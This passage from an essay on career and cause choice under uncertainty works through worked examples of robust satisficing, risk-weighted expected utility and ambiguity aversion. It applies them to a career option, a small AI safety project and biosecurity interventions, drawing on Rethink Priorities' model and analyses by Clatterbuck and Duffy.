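Berger and Bosetti quote climate researchers who think most climate policy choices need methods that don't require unambiguous probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss one such method, robust satisficing, which means choosing an option that does well enough across many scenarios instead of the one that does best on average.

The result depends on what she counts as doing well enough. If she requires only that an option do no net harm in expectation, the safe job passes in every scenario, but the career fails whenever harm is more likely than benefit. If she requires at least 5 units of good, the job always fails. The career passes for about 58% of the possible combinations of the two probabilities. She can treat that 58% as a likelihood only if she considers every combination equally plausible, but she turned to this method because she had no basis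 for weighting them.

Looking for where an option fails can still help her improve it. Suppose she takes the career but has outside reviewers check her results and hold back anything dangerous. This lowers her chance of doing good to between 6 and 12%, and her chance of causing harm to at most 4%. The expected value is now between 2 and 12.

| Option | Lowest | Midpoint | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
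| Career | −20 | 7.5 | 35 |
| Career with outside review | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Safe job | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Review lowers the career's estimated value by half a unit at the midpoint, but it makes the career better than the safe job under every probability. If she compares midpoints, she should reject the review, but the difference is far smaller than the error in her inputs. Real precautions rarely remove this much of the danger, and the reviewers might be wrong about what is dangerous.

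### How caution changes the ranking

Rethink Priorities' model lets users compare causes under different attitudes to risk. Its default figures for a small AI safety project are a 96.4% chance of no effect and a 70% chance that any effect is good. The project therefore has a 2.52% chance of helping and a 1.08% chance of doing harm. If we assume, for illustration, that it would do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, its expected value is 1.44 units, slightly more than the safe job's 1 unit.

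In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on the organisation's research, Clatterbuck (2024) describes three kinds of caution. People may want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, avoid wasting their own efforts or making things worse, or avoid unknown odds. The table applies a simple version of each to the project.

| Attitude | Project | Safe job |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected value | 1.44 | 1 |
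| Avoids the worst outcomes for the world | 2.88 | 1 |
| Avoids failing or doing harm herself | −2.1 | 1 |
| Avoids unknown odds | −0.7 | 1 |

The second and third rows use risk-weighted expected utility, one of the two theories Rethink Priorities applied. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the gain from each step up to a better one, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Squaring the probabilities is a simple way to represent caution.

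Her worst outcome is −100. She has a 98.92% chance of doing at least 100 units better than that, and a 2.52% chance of doing 200 units better. If she is cautious about her own results, she squares these probabilities, and the value is −100 + 0.9892² × 100 + 0.0252² × 100, or about −2.1. Without the squares, the sum is 1.44.

If she is cautious about the fate of the world instead, the worst outcome is extinction. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. Raising that chance by one in a million raises its square by 1.8 in a million, so preventing extinction counts for 1.8 times as much as before. The safe job's benefits last only if humanity survives, so their weight falls from 90% to 81%. The project's value relative to the job therefore doubles, to 2.88. If the project were more likely to do harm than good, the same caution would make it look twice as bad.

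In the last row, she doesn't trust the 70% and thinks the chance of a good effect could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The project's expected value is then between −0.7 and 2.9, and she judges it by the lower figure. The project beats the job only if the chance of a good effect is above about 64%, so a drop from 70% to 63% would reverse the ranking. When an effect could be good or bad, an error of a few percentage points can matter even though none of the probabilities is tiny.

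Resolving that doubt is valuable even to someone who only maximises expected value. Suppose she could find out in advance whether any effect the project had would be good. There is a 70% chance she would learn that it would be, making the project worth 3.6, and a 30% chance she would learn that it would be harmful and take the job instead. The average is 2.82, nearly twice the 1.44 she started with. The commenter on Hassan's post who reported the model's defaults similarly advised anyone somewhat averse to risk to settle first whether the effect would be good or bad.

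The talk also covers an analysis by Laura Duffy, who counted only the next three generations. In one of her scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect and a 55% chance that the effect is good, which gives an 11% chance of helping and a 9% chance of doing harm. If the two effects were equally large, the expected harm would cancel more than four fifths of the expected benefit. Duffy assumed that the harm would be smaller than the benefit, and found that projects expected to lower the risk by less than 0.015 percentage points per billion dollars were roughly comparable to the Against Malaria Foundation, while much more effective ones did 10 to 50 times as much good. A project with a large enough effect can be worthwhile despite a substantial chance of backfiring, but the chance of harm matters a great deal when the effect is modest.

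Duffy also compared existential-risk projects with each other. The riskier ones quickly became worse than doing nothing by the standards of people who dislike unknown odds or are cautious about their own impact. When the chance of backfiring was high enough, they also looked bad to some people who mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes. Clatterbuck adds that extinction may not be the worst outcome, since humanity could survive for a very long time in a terrible state.

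Clatterbuck gives some examples from biosecurity and calls them speculative. Searching for dangerous viruses, or creating them to prepare vaccines, could have a very high expected value, but the results could help somebody start a pandemic. Technology for producing new vaccines quickly is safer, though it might also make viruses easier to engineer. Protective equipment and air filters may have a lower expected value, but it is hard to see how they could make an extinction-level pandemic more likely, and they would do some good even if no such pandemic came.
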